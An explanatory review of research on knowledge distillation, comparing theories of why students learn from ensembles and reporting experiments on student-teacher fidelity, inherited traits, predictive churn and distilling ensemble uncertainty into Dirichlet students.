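In the theorem the student recovers nearly all of the gain, but here it recovered between 40% and 84%. The three widest networks recovered the most, perhaps because a wide network has more room for features it would otherwise not learn. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with only ten categories, two of the wide students came within 0.02 points of their ensembles.

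With one teacher instead of ten, the self-distilled students achieved between 66% and 93% of the improvement that the ensemble's students achieved, whereas the theorem implies about half. So most of a student's gain over ordinary training in these experiments doesn't require an ensemble, and a good student score is weak evidence that the student learned the combined knowledge of all ten members.

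Another test distilled the ensemble ten times with different seeds and averaged the ten students. If every student had learned all the ensemble's features, averaging them would add nothing. For ResNet-34, it raised accuracy from 73.57% to 75.60%, a gain of 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 points for averaging ten ordinary networks. Across the six networks, averaging students gained between a quarter and a half of what averaging ordinary networks gained. The students are therefore more alike than ordinary networks, as the theory implies, but averaging still helps, so each student is still missing some of the ensemble's features.

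Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for the multiple views directly. They took the channels output by an intermediate layer of a trained network and trained new networks on only a fraction of them. In one case, cutting the channels to an eighth reduced a single network's accuracy from 76.12% to 69.21%, but the accuracy of an ensemble of eight such networks fell only from 79.63% to 78.20%. A single network could therefore recognize most images from a small part of the information. The test is weaker evidence about what ensembles do, because the eight networks used different eighths and so together had access to all the channels.

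They also found that averaging doesn't help on every kind of data. On artificial data drawn from bell curves, with labels from a randomly chosen network, the best ensembles were generally no more accurate than the best single networks (in one case, 79.6% for the ensemble and 80.3% for the single network). This suggests that something in the structure of real images makes ensembles useful, but it doesn't show that the structure consists of multiple views.

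### Models that cannot learn new features

Much of the earlier theory treated a neural network as a neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, in which the random starting weights fix a large set of features and training changes only how the model combines them. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that this theory can't explain distillation, and their experiments support them. On CIFAR-100, one NTK model scored 31.90% alone, 38.32% as an ensemble of ten and 31.38% after distillation, so the student recovered none of the ensemble's gain. Of nine models of this general type on CIFAR-10, seven got no benefit from distillation and the other two recovered 9% and 16% of the gain. These comparisons slightly understate the benefit of distillation because they use the best of ten single models as the baseline, not their average, but the contrast with ordinary networks is large.

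This is because each NTK model has its own fixed features. An ensemble of ten has ten sets, and no training target can give a single model the other nine. Training the sum of all ten directly gave 41.47%, better than the ensemble, so for these models the benefit comes from size. An ordinary network can learn new features if they help it fit the target, so the ensemble's knowledge can be transferred to it.

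### Soft labels as estimates of the true probabilities

A simpler explanation of why distillation works is that hard labels are noisy. Suppose 70% of all pictures resembling a certain blurry one show cats and 30% show dogs. The hard label is a single random draw with these probabilities. A student that gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2 has a loss of 0.22 if the label is "cat" and 1.61 if it is "dog", which averages 0.64 over many draws. A teacher that supplied the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, would give the student a loss of 0.64 every time.

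Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that, for any fixed student, the loss computed from the true class probabilities has the same average as the loss from hard labels, and its variance is never higher. Less noise in the loss should let the student learn more from the same number of examples.

Real teachers can only estimate the true probabilities, so Menon and colleagues bound how far the student's training loss can be from the loss it is meant to approximate. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows. The other part depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and more examples don't reduce it. On this account, an ensemble should be a good teacher because averaging removes some of the random error in its members' estimates.

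This theory explains why a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student, which the multi-view account doesn't address. Menon and colleagues trained ResNet teachers of 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student. They also built artificial teachers with identical accuracy but differently distorted probabilities, and the undistorted teacher produced the best student.

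The noise account and the multi-view account conflict. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, every image has exactly one correct class, so the hard labels are the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues' result implies no benefit from soft labels in that case, and the ensemble's soft labels are further from the true probabilities than the hard labels. The student still benefits from the soft labels because their slight errors force it to learn features it would otherwise have skipped.

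The two accounts also treat disagreement among ensemble members differently. Menon and colleagues suggest that a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect ambiguity in the data, not gaps in what the teacher has learned. On this view, disagreement is error that averaging should remove. In the multi-view account, the student gains only because the members have learned different features.

Another problem with the noise account is that lower loss doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li note that averaging several models that guess at random reduces the loss, but the average is still guessing. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) raises a similar objection to Menon and colleagues' explanation, which doesn't show why reducing this loss should improve the student's accuracy. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* also credits ensembles with reducing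 variance, and its performance guarantee is for log-loss, so the same objection applies.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, analyse the same trade-off image by image. They split a network's expected error into unavoidable noise, bias (how far the average trained network is from the correct answer) and variance (how much networks from different training runs differ from that average). Training on soft labels pulls the student away from the hard label, which raises bias. It also makes students from different training runs more alike, which lowers variance. The researchers assume this fall in variance, based on earlier experiments, and do not prove it.

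Zhou and colleagues use the term "regularization samples" for images on which the variance effect dominates the gradient. At temperature 1, these are roughly the images on which the student is already more confident of the right answer than its teacher is. Too many of them seem to reduce the student's accuracy. In one CIFAR-100 experiment at temperature 4, they compared an ordinary teacher with one trained using label smoothing, which mixes a little uniform probability into each hard label. The smoothed teacher was more accurate (76.55% against 75.61%), but its student was slightly less accurate (74.59% against 74.92%). The smoothed teacher's student also had more regularization samples, about 24,800 of the 50,000 training images compared with 17,700.

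Dropping the soft labels on images where the teacher is less sure than the student lowered the student's accuracy from 74.92% to 74.59%. Giving them less weight raised it to 75.78%. So the teacher's probabilities are still useful on those images.

### Distillation as regularization

Regularization restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, to keep it from fitting the noise. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) shows that self-distillation can work purely through regularization, without giving the student any new information about the task.

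The analysis uses a classical method that fits a smooth curve to data by adding up basic patterns. Each pattern has a strength d, which is high for patterns that the method fits easily. Fitting the data multiplies the part of the labels that matches a pattern by d / (c + d), where c is a positive number that sets the amount of regularization. Self-distillation then fits the resulting predictions, which multiplies that part by a similar factor again. The table shows the fraction that remains if c stays at 1, though in the actual analysis c changes from round to round.

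| Strength of the pattern | Ordinary training | One round of self-distillation | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

The weak patterns, which often fit noise, disappear first, so each round leaves the model with fewer patterns. Mobahi and colleagues conclude that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, while more rounds cause the model to underfit, until the solution eventually collapses to zero.

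Work from 2026 makes this more precise for linear models. *Optimal Self-Distillation for Rectified Flow via Linear Probing* (2026) studies ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. The student's targets are a mixture of the true values, with weight 1 − ξ, and the teacher's predictions, with weight ξ. The student's expected error is then a quadratic function of ξ:

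Error(ξ) = R − 2ξ(R − C) + ξ²D

Here R is the teacher's expected error, C is the average product of the teacher's errors and those of a student trained only on the teacher's predictions, and D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The best ξ is (R − C) / D, which reduces the error by (R − C)² / D.

If the penalty λ is too weak, the best ξ is positive, so the student should partly copy the teacher's predictions. If λ is too strong, the best ξ is negative, so the student should move away from those predictions. If λ is already at its best value, one round of self-distillation gains nothing. In this setting, self-distillation has the same effect as tuning the penalty, at least for a single round.

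Several rounds of self-distillation can do more than one. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) considers all smooth rules for shrinking strong and weak patterns by different amounts, including ridge regression. It proves that repeated self-distillation with any fixed penalty approaches the best such rule as the number of rounds grows, provided the mixing weights are well chosen. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) finds, in a simple case, that the student does better with the teacher's training inputs than with fresh ones, but Menon and colleagues' analysis assumes for simplicity that the teacher and student train on separate examples.

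These results explain why a student can beat a single teacher, but they can't explain why ensembles help. Each of these models has one best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so training it with ten different seeds gives the same model every time. Allen-Zhu and Li make this point about kernel methods in general, so they looked for a setting where the random seed affects what the network learns.

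### Does a second round of self-distillation help?

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, tested the multi-view account by repeating self-distillation. If each student combines its teacher's features with some of its own, each new student should have more features than the last, and accuracy should rise with every round. If the theorem's arithmetic extends to later rounds, the error would fall from μ/2 to μ/4 and then to μ/8.

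They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 in twelve settings, which combined two architectures (ResNet-18 and VGG16), training with and without data augmentation (altering the training images to add variety), and three weights on the true labels. The first round improved accuracy in eleven settings, but accuracy rose at every round in only two. A typical sequence for ResNet-18 without augmentation was 95.57% for the original teacher, then 95.80%, 95.58% and 95.62%.

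This is fairly weak evidence against the simplest reading of the multi-view account. The changes are a few tenths of a point or less, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and a network that is already 95% accurate has little room to improve. Allen-Zhu and Li also noticed that further rounds add very little. This may be because the later students are no longer independent. Pham and colleagues measured how far each student's raw scores were from its teacher's and found that the gap shrank with each round. A student that follows its teacher closely is unlikely to learn a different feature by chance, so the implicit ensemble stops growing. This explanation is compatible with the multi-view account but isn't part of the theorem.

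The same paper found that a student improved as its teacher ensemble grew from two members to nine, but never matched the ensemble. It also found that an ensemble of independently trained networks did better than an ensemble of successive self-distilled students.

As an alternative, Pham and colleagues propose that self-distillation leads to flatter minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, and many researchers think that networks at flat minima generalize better. On CIFAR-10, students reached flatter minima than their teachers after one round, and further rounds made little difference, which fits the pattern in accuracy.

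Their own data also include evidence against the flatness explanation. They compared their students with networks trained by sharpness-aware minimization, which is designed to find flat minima. Without data augmentation, the self-distilled ResNet-18 students were flatter than the network trained with sharpness-aware minimization but less accurate, at 95.7% to 95.8% against 96.25%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the most accurate student was sharper than its teacher on both of their sharpness measures. Flatness therefore doesn't reliably predict which network is more accurate, and it doesn't explain why an ensemble should be a better teacher than a single network.

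One of their checks tested whether self-distillation only makes up for poor training, since the teachers in earlier studies were fairly weak. With a better-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, self-distillation still raised accuracy from 76.30% to 77.73%, and from 78.22% to 80.71% with data augmentation.

### The same solution, reached sooner

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that distillation makes good models easier to reach but doesn't lead to better ones. In their main setting, the teacher uses all the input variables and the student uses only some of them. For example, a teacher might predict house prices from size and location, and a student from size alone. In linear regression, fitting the student to the teacher's predictions gives the same line as fitting it to the actual prices. Xie and colleagues prove the equivalent result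 for a wider family of models, including logistic regression, both for unlimited data and for a fixed dataset.

The two versions of training differ in the path the student takes. Each training step moves the student according to the difference between its prediction and the target. Actual prices scatter around their average, which adds noise to every step, and the teacher's predictions remove this noise. The advantage is proportional to the variance of the labels and disappears if the labels are certain, which matches Menon and colleagues' condition. Menon and colleagues infer a better student, but Xie and colleagues prove that both versions end in the same place.

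They also tested a language model, the 2019 model GPT-2, although most of this theory leaves language models out. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on web text and used the entropy of its predictions to sort other text by how predictable it was. On each portion they trained a small GPT-2 twice, once on the text itself and once to imitate a medium GPT-2 trained on the same portion. The imitating student needed fewer steps to reach the same loss on every portion, and the saving was largest on the least predictable text. This is what we would expect from the noise account, since many different words can follow a given sentence and the actual next word is only one draw.

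A 2025 study of distillation scaling laws by Busbridge and colleagues found that with enough data, a student with the best choice of teacher does no better than the same model trained directly. The multi-view account is compatible with that finding. In the thought experiment, the network fails to learn the second feature only because too few images require it, so with enough images of head-on cars it would learn about headlights from the hard labels.

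The disagreement is about limited data, and it depends on whether training can reach one solution or many. Xie and colleagues' models have essentially one solution, so a student can't end up with only half of the features. Deep networks have many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and the ensemble gains on CIFAR-100 show that these solutions differ in useful ways. Xie and colleagues leave settings where training can stop at a poor solution to future work. Both effects could be real. Feature learning may matter most for small image datasets, and noise reduction for language models trained on huge amounts of text.

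### Teachers with different knowledge

Nearly all of this theory concerns one teacher, or several that differ only by chance. The multi-view theorem requires members that lack a relevant feature to give every answer a low score, so that the other members determine the ensemble's answer. In the theorem, members with different seeds do this because they have the same training data and miss features at random. There is no similar reason to expect low scores from a coding specialist on a mathematics question, and it may be confidently wrong.

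The mixture-prior method of Fang, Chen and colleagues uses the data to help determine which teacher to follow, and it comes with an upper bound on the student's error. One part of the bound measures the student's distance from each teacher, and another measures each teacher's distance from the true probabilities. Both parts weight the teachers separately for each input. A teacher that is wrong about mathematics therefore raises the bound only slightly if its weight on mathematics inputs is small, but it can raise the bound a lot if all teachers have equal weights on every input.

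## Image-classifier experiments: how closely the student copies the ensemble

In Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-100 experiments, students recovered between 40% and 84% of their ensemble's gain in accuracy. Those figures don't measure fidelity, which is how closely the students' predictions matched the ensemble's on each image.

### Two measures of fidelity

Stanton and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test images for which teacher and student rate the same category as most likely. Average predictive KL is the forward KL divergence from teacher to student, averaged over the test images, and it depends on the probabilities of all categories.

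Top-label agreement and KL divergence can rank students in opposite orders. Suppose the teacher gives three categories probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). A student that gives (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) disagrees with the teacher on the top label but has a KL of 0.005. A student that gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) agrees on the top label but has a KL of 1.46.

Two good classifiers often agree anyway, so Stanton and colleagues also trained a control student, using the same distillation procedure but a separately trained teacher. If the control agrees with the real student's teacher about as often as the real student does, the agreement mostly reflects general accuracy. They gave the true labels no weight in the loss, so each student was trained only to match its teacher. Adding the true labels usually lowered agreement.

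### A ceiling of about 86%

Distillation worked as expected on an easy task. The teacher, a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, got about 85% of test digits right. A student with the same architecture trained on the teacher's labels for 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of these extra characters, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

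On CIFAR-100 the agreement was much lower. Stanton and colleagues distilled five ResNet-56 networks into one ResNet-56 and tried many ways of varying the training images. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, did best, with 86% test agreement at temperature 4, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping at the same temperature. The control students often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much, so most of that 86% is not evidence that the student copied this particular ensemble.

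Higher fidelity didn't always mean higher accuracy. When a ResNet-56 imitated a single ResNet-56, adding synthetic training images raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher and could remain more accurate only by differing from it. With an ensemble of three as the teacher, adding images raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy, because the ensemble was more accurate than the student.

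The pattern was similar on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model must classify as positive or negative.

| Data | Members in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
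| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

The IMDB figures look high partly because there are only two possible answers. Two models with the accuracies in the last row would agree on about 70% of reviews even if their errors were independent.

On CIFAR-100, the student's agreement with the ensemble kept rising as the ensemble grew to twelve members, although the student's accuracy stopped improving at about four. Stanton and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles are easier to copy because averaging more members smooths the probabilities of unlikely categories. Averaging would also remove the errors peculiar to one random seed, which a student is unlikely to reproduce on new images.

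### Capacity, architecture and data

The student's size alone doesn't explain why it copies the ensemble imperfectly. Agreement was also below 80% when a ResNet-56 imitated a single other ResNet-56, even though the student could have matched that teacher exactly by having the same weights. Doubling the student's depth raised its agreement with an ensemble by at most 3 points. Agreement was also imperfect with VGG-16, a different kind of image network, where it never exceeded 85%.

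Another possibility is that the student had too few images, or the wrong ones, to learn the teacher's behavior. But more varied images helped only a little, and adding random noise or pictures from an unrelated dataset made the student worse on every measure.

Stanton and colleagues also tested whether it matters that students usually train on their teachers' images. They trained the ensemble on half of CIFAR-100 and compared students distilled on that half, on the other half, and on both. The student distilled on the half the ensemble had not seen was more faithful to the ensemble than the one distilled on the ensemble's own half, but less accurate. Using both halves gave the best result, but agreement with the ensemble still peaked at about 85%.

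### Why training stops short

The student often fails to match its teacher even on the images used for distillation. With simple cropping and flipping, a ResNet-56 student matched its teacher on nearly all of them. Adding 50,000 synthetic images lowered agreement on the distillation images to 95%. Agreement was between 80% and 90% with rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, and only 60% with all three combined, for a single teacher. Yet the student trained with all three agreed better with its teacher on test images than some students trained with milder changes, which had matched their teacher more closely in training. A student needs many varied examples to learn how its teacher behaves, but each addition makes the training problem harder to solve.

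To isolate the training problem, Stanton and colleagues distilled one ResNet-20 into another. Training for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, gave 79% agreement on the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs gave only 83%, and switching to a different training algorithm made it worse. They then started the student at a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

starting weights = λ × (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

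With λ at 0.25 or below, the student started too far from the teacher's solution, and training converged to a different, worse one. At 0.375, it started close enough to reach the teacher's solution, and agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, with test agreement at 77.1% against 77.2% from a random start.

This is strong evidence that training can miss a perfect solution even when one exists. The evidence is less direct for ensembles, because an ensemble has no single set of weights near which a student could start, and nobody has shown that one ResNet-56 can exactly reproduce an ensemble of five. Optimisation also can't be the whole explanation, because the students that matched their teachers on nearly all training images under light augmentation still differed from them on new images.

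Among students of ensembles, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites the same link between fidelity and calibration in work on language models.

### Properties that pass on even when predictions differ

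A student could still resemble its teacher in ways that ordinary test images don't reveal. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) first confirmed on ImageNet that a distilled student doesn't agree with its teacher much more often than an independently trained student does. They then compared the two students on other properties.

The first property tested was localisation, meaning which part of an image drives the prediction. The distilled student's map of important regions was closer to the teacher's than the independent student's map was on significantly more than half of the 5,000 test images, where chance would give 50%.

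The student also inherited colour invariance from its teacher. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with randomly altered colours, and its prediction then stayed the same for 92.5% of images when their colours were changed. The figure was 71.3% for an independent ResNet-18 and 82.1% for a ResNet-18 distilled from the ResNet-50, although the student's training included no altered colours. A student whose teacher had no colour training scored considerably lower, so the invariance came from the colour-trained teacher and not from distillation in general.

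The distilled students also inherited weaknesses. Images altered to fool a ResNet-50 teacher fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students between 48% and 52% of the time. In a test with a different teacher, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally often.

In another experiment, the teacher classified faces by gender and was less accurate for one racial group because of the mix of faces in its training data. The student's training data was balanced, and without a teacher it was about equally accurate for all groups. Distillation raised its overall accuracy, but raised it less for that group. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that distillation can change a language model's social biases in ways that standard scores don't reflect.

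Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. With two input variables, the classifier has three unknowns (two weights and a constant). A true label gives only the side of the line a point lies on, and many lines put every training point on the correct side. A teacher's score gives an exact equation for each point, so three points that don't lie on one line are enough to recover all three unknowns. The student then has the teacher's boundary everywhere, including where it had no data.

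Deep networks have no such guarantee, but the experiments show a similar effect. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on plain, coloured and photo-background digits, then distilled it using only the plain ones. On coloured digits, the overlap between the student's and teacher's decision regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 for an independent student and 0.67 for a distilled one. On plain digits it was above 0.9 for both. Distillation may look so ineffective on ordinary test images because any two good models already agree on most of them, which leaves little room for improvement.

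All of these teachers were single networks, though. The study shows that students pick up a teacher's traits, but it doesn't show which members' traits they pick up when the members of an ensemble differ. The transfer of traits was also much weaker when a transformer taught a convolutional network.

### Teachers that attend to different parts of an image

Stanton and colleagues treat low fidelity as a failure of training, but Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why does Knowledge Distillation Work?* that it is a natural result of learning from diverse teachers. They distilled two ResNet-50 teachers into a ResNet-18 and measured the overlap between the teachers' attention maps, which mark the image regions that influence a prediction. To vary the overlap, they trained each model with either weak or strong augmentation. The table shows four of the eight combinations on CIFAR-100.

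| Strong augmentation for | Overlap of teachers' attention | Agreement in training | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the models | 0.59 | 95% | 79.52% |
| Student only | 0.56 | 79% | 81.29% |
| Student and one teacher | 0.51 | 85% | 81.95% |
| Student and both teachers | 0.54 | 89% | 81.37% |

The most accurate student had the two most different teachers, but most of its gain appeared even when only the student's images were strongly augmented. The row for student-only augmentation also has the lowest agreement, although its teachers overlapped more than those in the two rows below it. So agreement here seems to depend at least as much on whether teachers and student trained on similar images as on whether the teachers differ. On ordinary ImageNet, all eight combinations had accuracies within 0.4 points of each other.

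To test whether diversity between teachers lowers their agreement with the student, Guo and colleagues gave one teacher the left half of each image and the other the right half. Overlap between the teachers fell, and agreement with the student fell in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 95% to 76%. Half an image also gives each teacher less information, so the drop in agreement may not be due to diversity. The forced diversity did not help the student either. On CIFAR-100, the gap between its training and validation accuracy widened in seven of eight cases.

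Their agreement figures also come from training images, whereas the 86% ceiling is for test images, so both studies can be right. Diverse teachers may be harder to copy in training and still teach well, and a closer copy of a much more accurate ensemble would still be a better classifier.

### Disagreement between repeated training runs

Companies regularly retrain their models in service, and the new version often gives different answers from the old one even when its accuracy is the same. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, call this predictive churn and would ideally measure it as the share of examples on which the two versions disagree. Random starting weights, the order of the training data and the hardware all contribute. Churn creates extra work because people may have to check which version is right when the two disagree.

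Jiang and colleagues prove that training a new model under a limit on churn is closely related to distilling from the old one. Let p be the true class probabilities, g the old model's probabilities, and let KL from g measure churn. The best model within the limit is then

h = λp + (1 − λ)g

When the new model's KL divergence from the old model is limited, its best prediction is the arithmetic pool, or weighted average, of the true probabilities and the old model's. A distillation loss that gives the true labels weight λ has the same target. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.7 and the old model gives 0.9. If the limit on KL is 0.02, λ is about 0.35 and the new model should give 0.83. In practice nobody knows the right λ in advance, so people try several values.

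Here the teacher is the old model. An ensemble instead reduces churn by averaging out the differences between training runs. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes ensembles as the best method known at the time, and finds that distillation beat all the other existing methods it tried. The paper's own method, AMC, did better than an ensemble with about a seventh of the computation. *Reducing Model Jitter* (2022) applies both ensembling and distillation to semantic parsers, which turn sentences into formal commands.

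The evidence on whether a student distilled from an ensemble keeps the ensemble's stability is indirect. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, students of one ensemble were more alike than ordinary networks. If two students each agree with the same ensemble on 86% of images, they must agree with each other on at least 72%, so they could still disagree on up to 28%. Retraining the ensemble as well would add more disagreement.

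### Fidelity in newer and larger models

Later studies support the distinction between fidelity and accuracy, but some find that distillation makes students considerably more like their teachers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, distillation lowered the KL divergence between teacher and student, by more than half on average. The students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. The study compared distilled students with students trained without a teacher, which is an easier test than Stanton and colleagues' control with an unrelated teacher.

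The amount of training data also matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of their teacher's training data. Distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with 10% of CIFAR-100, but by only 2 points with the full dataset. When data was scarce, the distilled students' internal features were also much closer to the teacher's than those of students trained on labels. A student with few images seems to depend more on its teacher, and so may copy it more closely.

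In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied language-model students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each student gave its teacher's final answer and how well it scored on six sets of maths problems. The two were negatively correlated on all six sets, and the correlation was statistically significant on two. The researchers conclude that good students depart from their teachers, but student size may also explain the correlation, since larger students scored higher and agreed less with their teachers.

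They also measured how much the students' written reasoning overlapped with their teachers' wording. Distillation increased the overlap, but the overlap had no significant correlation with the scores. The teacher still mattered, since adding heavy random noise to its raw scores cut one small student's accuracy from 56% to 6%.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, objects to the common inference that a student that matches its teacher's score has also kept the abilities behind that score. As one example, Wang cites a study that altered the input programs given to distilled code models without changing what the programs do, and found discrepancies in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy tests missed. Wang accepts that some differences are improvements, as when a student is less overconfident than its teacher.

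### What image classifiers cannot show about agents

An image classifier's answer has no effect on the next image, but the actions of an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, determine the situation it faces next. If a student matched its teacher's choice 86% of the time at each step, and the steps were independent, it would follow the same ten-step path only about 22% of the time. After the first difference, the two would be in different situations, so comparing their next actions would no longer measure fidelity in the same sense.

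There are often several ways to fix a bug, so a different path is not necessarily worse. Top-1 agreement would count every alternative as a failure to copy. It would also miss abilities that Wang lists for coding agents, such as recovering from a failed attempt, because a test with one answer per image cannot measure them.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a standard set of real software bugs. The student, trained on records of the teacher's work, used all the teacher's types of action, but its choices among them were more concentrated, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could improve success rates, but a difference of about one percentage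 point is weak support. Because the student had only one teacher, the comparison also can't show how an agent would act after learning from several teachers that work differently.

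## Uncertainty experiments: whether the student keeps the members' disagreement

Fidelity measures how closely a student matches the ensemble's pooled prediction, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the student kept the members' disagreement. If one member gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and 0.1 of showing a dog, and another gives the reverse, an ordinary student has the same target as if both had given 0.5 to each.

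The standard way to separate the two cases uses entropy:

Total uncertainty = entropy of the members' average prediction

Data uncertainty = average entropy of the members' separate predictions

Knowledge uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats, the two cases come out as follows.

| Members' predictions | Total | Data | Knowledge |
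|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Data uncertainty is high when the photograph is too blurry for anyone to identify, and more training pictures wouldn't reduce it. Knowledge uncertainty is high when the members have seen few pictures like this one and have generalized differently from them. New labels help mainly where knowledge uncertainty is high, so the distinction matters when choosing which pictures to pay people to label. An ordinary student produces only one entropy, which at best matches the total of the two uncertainties.

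### A student that outputs a Dirichlet distribution

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, trained one network to output a description of all the members' predictions instead of their average. The description is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities, with one positive parameter α(k) for each answer. The average list gives answer k the probability α(k)/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. A larger α₀ clusters the lists more tightly around that average. With two answers and parameters (1, 1), every split from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is equally likely, and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.19. With parameters (50, 50), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but nearly all splits are close to it and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.005.

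The student computes each parameter as α(k) = exp(z(k)), where z(k) is its raw score for answer k, so its average prediction is the ordinary softmax. Adding 5 to every score leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies every α(k) by about 148. The student uses the overall level of its scores, which has no effect in an ordinary classifier, to encode how much the members agree.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the members' predictions under the student's distribution. For one input and M members, it is

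Loss = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σₖ ln Γ(α(k)) − Σₖ (α(k) − 1) × (1/M) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(k)

Here pᵢ(k) is member i's probability for answer k, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The loss depends on the members only through their average log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the geometric pool before rescaling. This pool is (0.3, 0.3) for the members that disagree about the cat and (0.5, 0.5) for the members that agree. Rescaling would make the two identical, but this loss doesn't rescale, so the disagreement still shows in how far the pool's sum falls below one.

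The Dirichlet distribution that best fits the two disagreeing members has parameters of about (0.65, 0.65) and a knowledge uncertainty of 0.26. So even a student that minimized the loss perfectly would understate the members' disagreement, which is 0.368, because a Dirichlet distribution can't concentrate on two separate points.

### Results on small images

Malinin and colleagues first used an artificial problem with three interleaved spirals of points and an ensemble of 100 small networks. Near the training points, the student correctly separated data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. Farther away, its knowledge uncertainty was low in some regions where it had seen no data. Adding a ring of distant points to the distillation data, labelled with the ensemble's predictions, fixed this.

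They then trained ensembles of 100 VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. At the start of training, a Dirichlet student's distribution is centred on an even split between the classes, whereas the members assign nearly all the probability to one class on most training images. Malinin and colleagues therefore raised the temperature of both the student and the members at first and lowered it to 1 during training, and found this essential. Some of their students also trained on extra images from a different dataset, which the ensemble also labelled.

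The table gives the CIFAR-100 results. The error-detection score measures how well a model's uncertainty identifies its own mistakes, and higher is better. The last column is the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from LSUN scene photographs. It is the percent chance that a random LSUN image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-100 image, so guessing scores 50. The ensemble and the Dirichlet students use knowledge uncertainty in this column, and the others have only total uncertainty.

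| Model | Error rate | Error detection | Detecting unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 30.4% | 72.5 | 75.6 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3% | 75.0 | 88.4 |
| Ordinary student | 28.0% | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet student | 27.9% | 73.7 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary student, extra images | 28.2% | 74.0 | 80.6 |
| Dirichlet student, extra images | 28.0% | 74.0 | 86.5 |

The ordinary student inherited more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but none of its gain in detecting unfamiliar images, which it did slightly worse than a network trained alone. The Dirichlet student recovered most of the detection gain. The extra images account for part of the best result, since they also improved the ordinary student by almost seven points.

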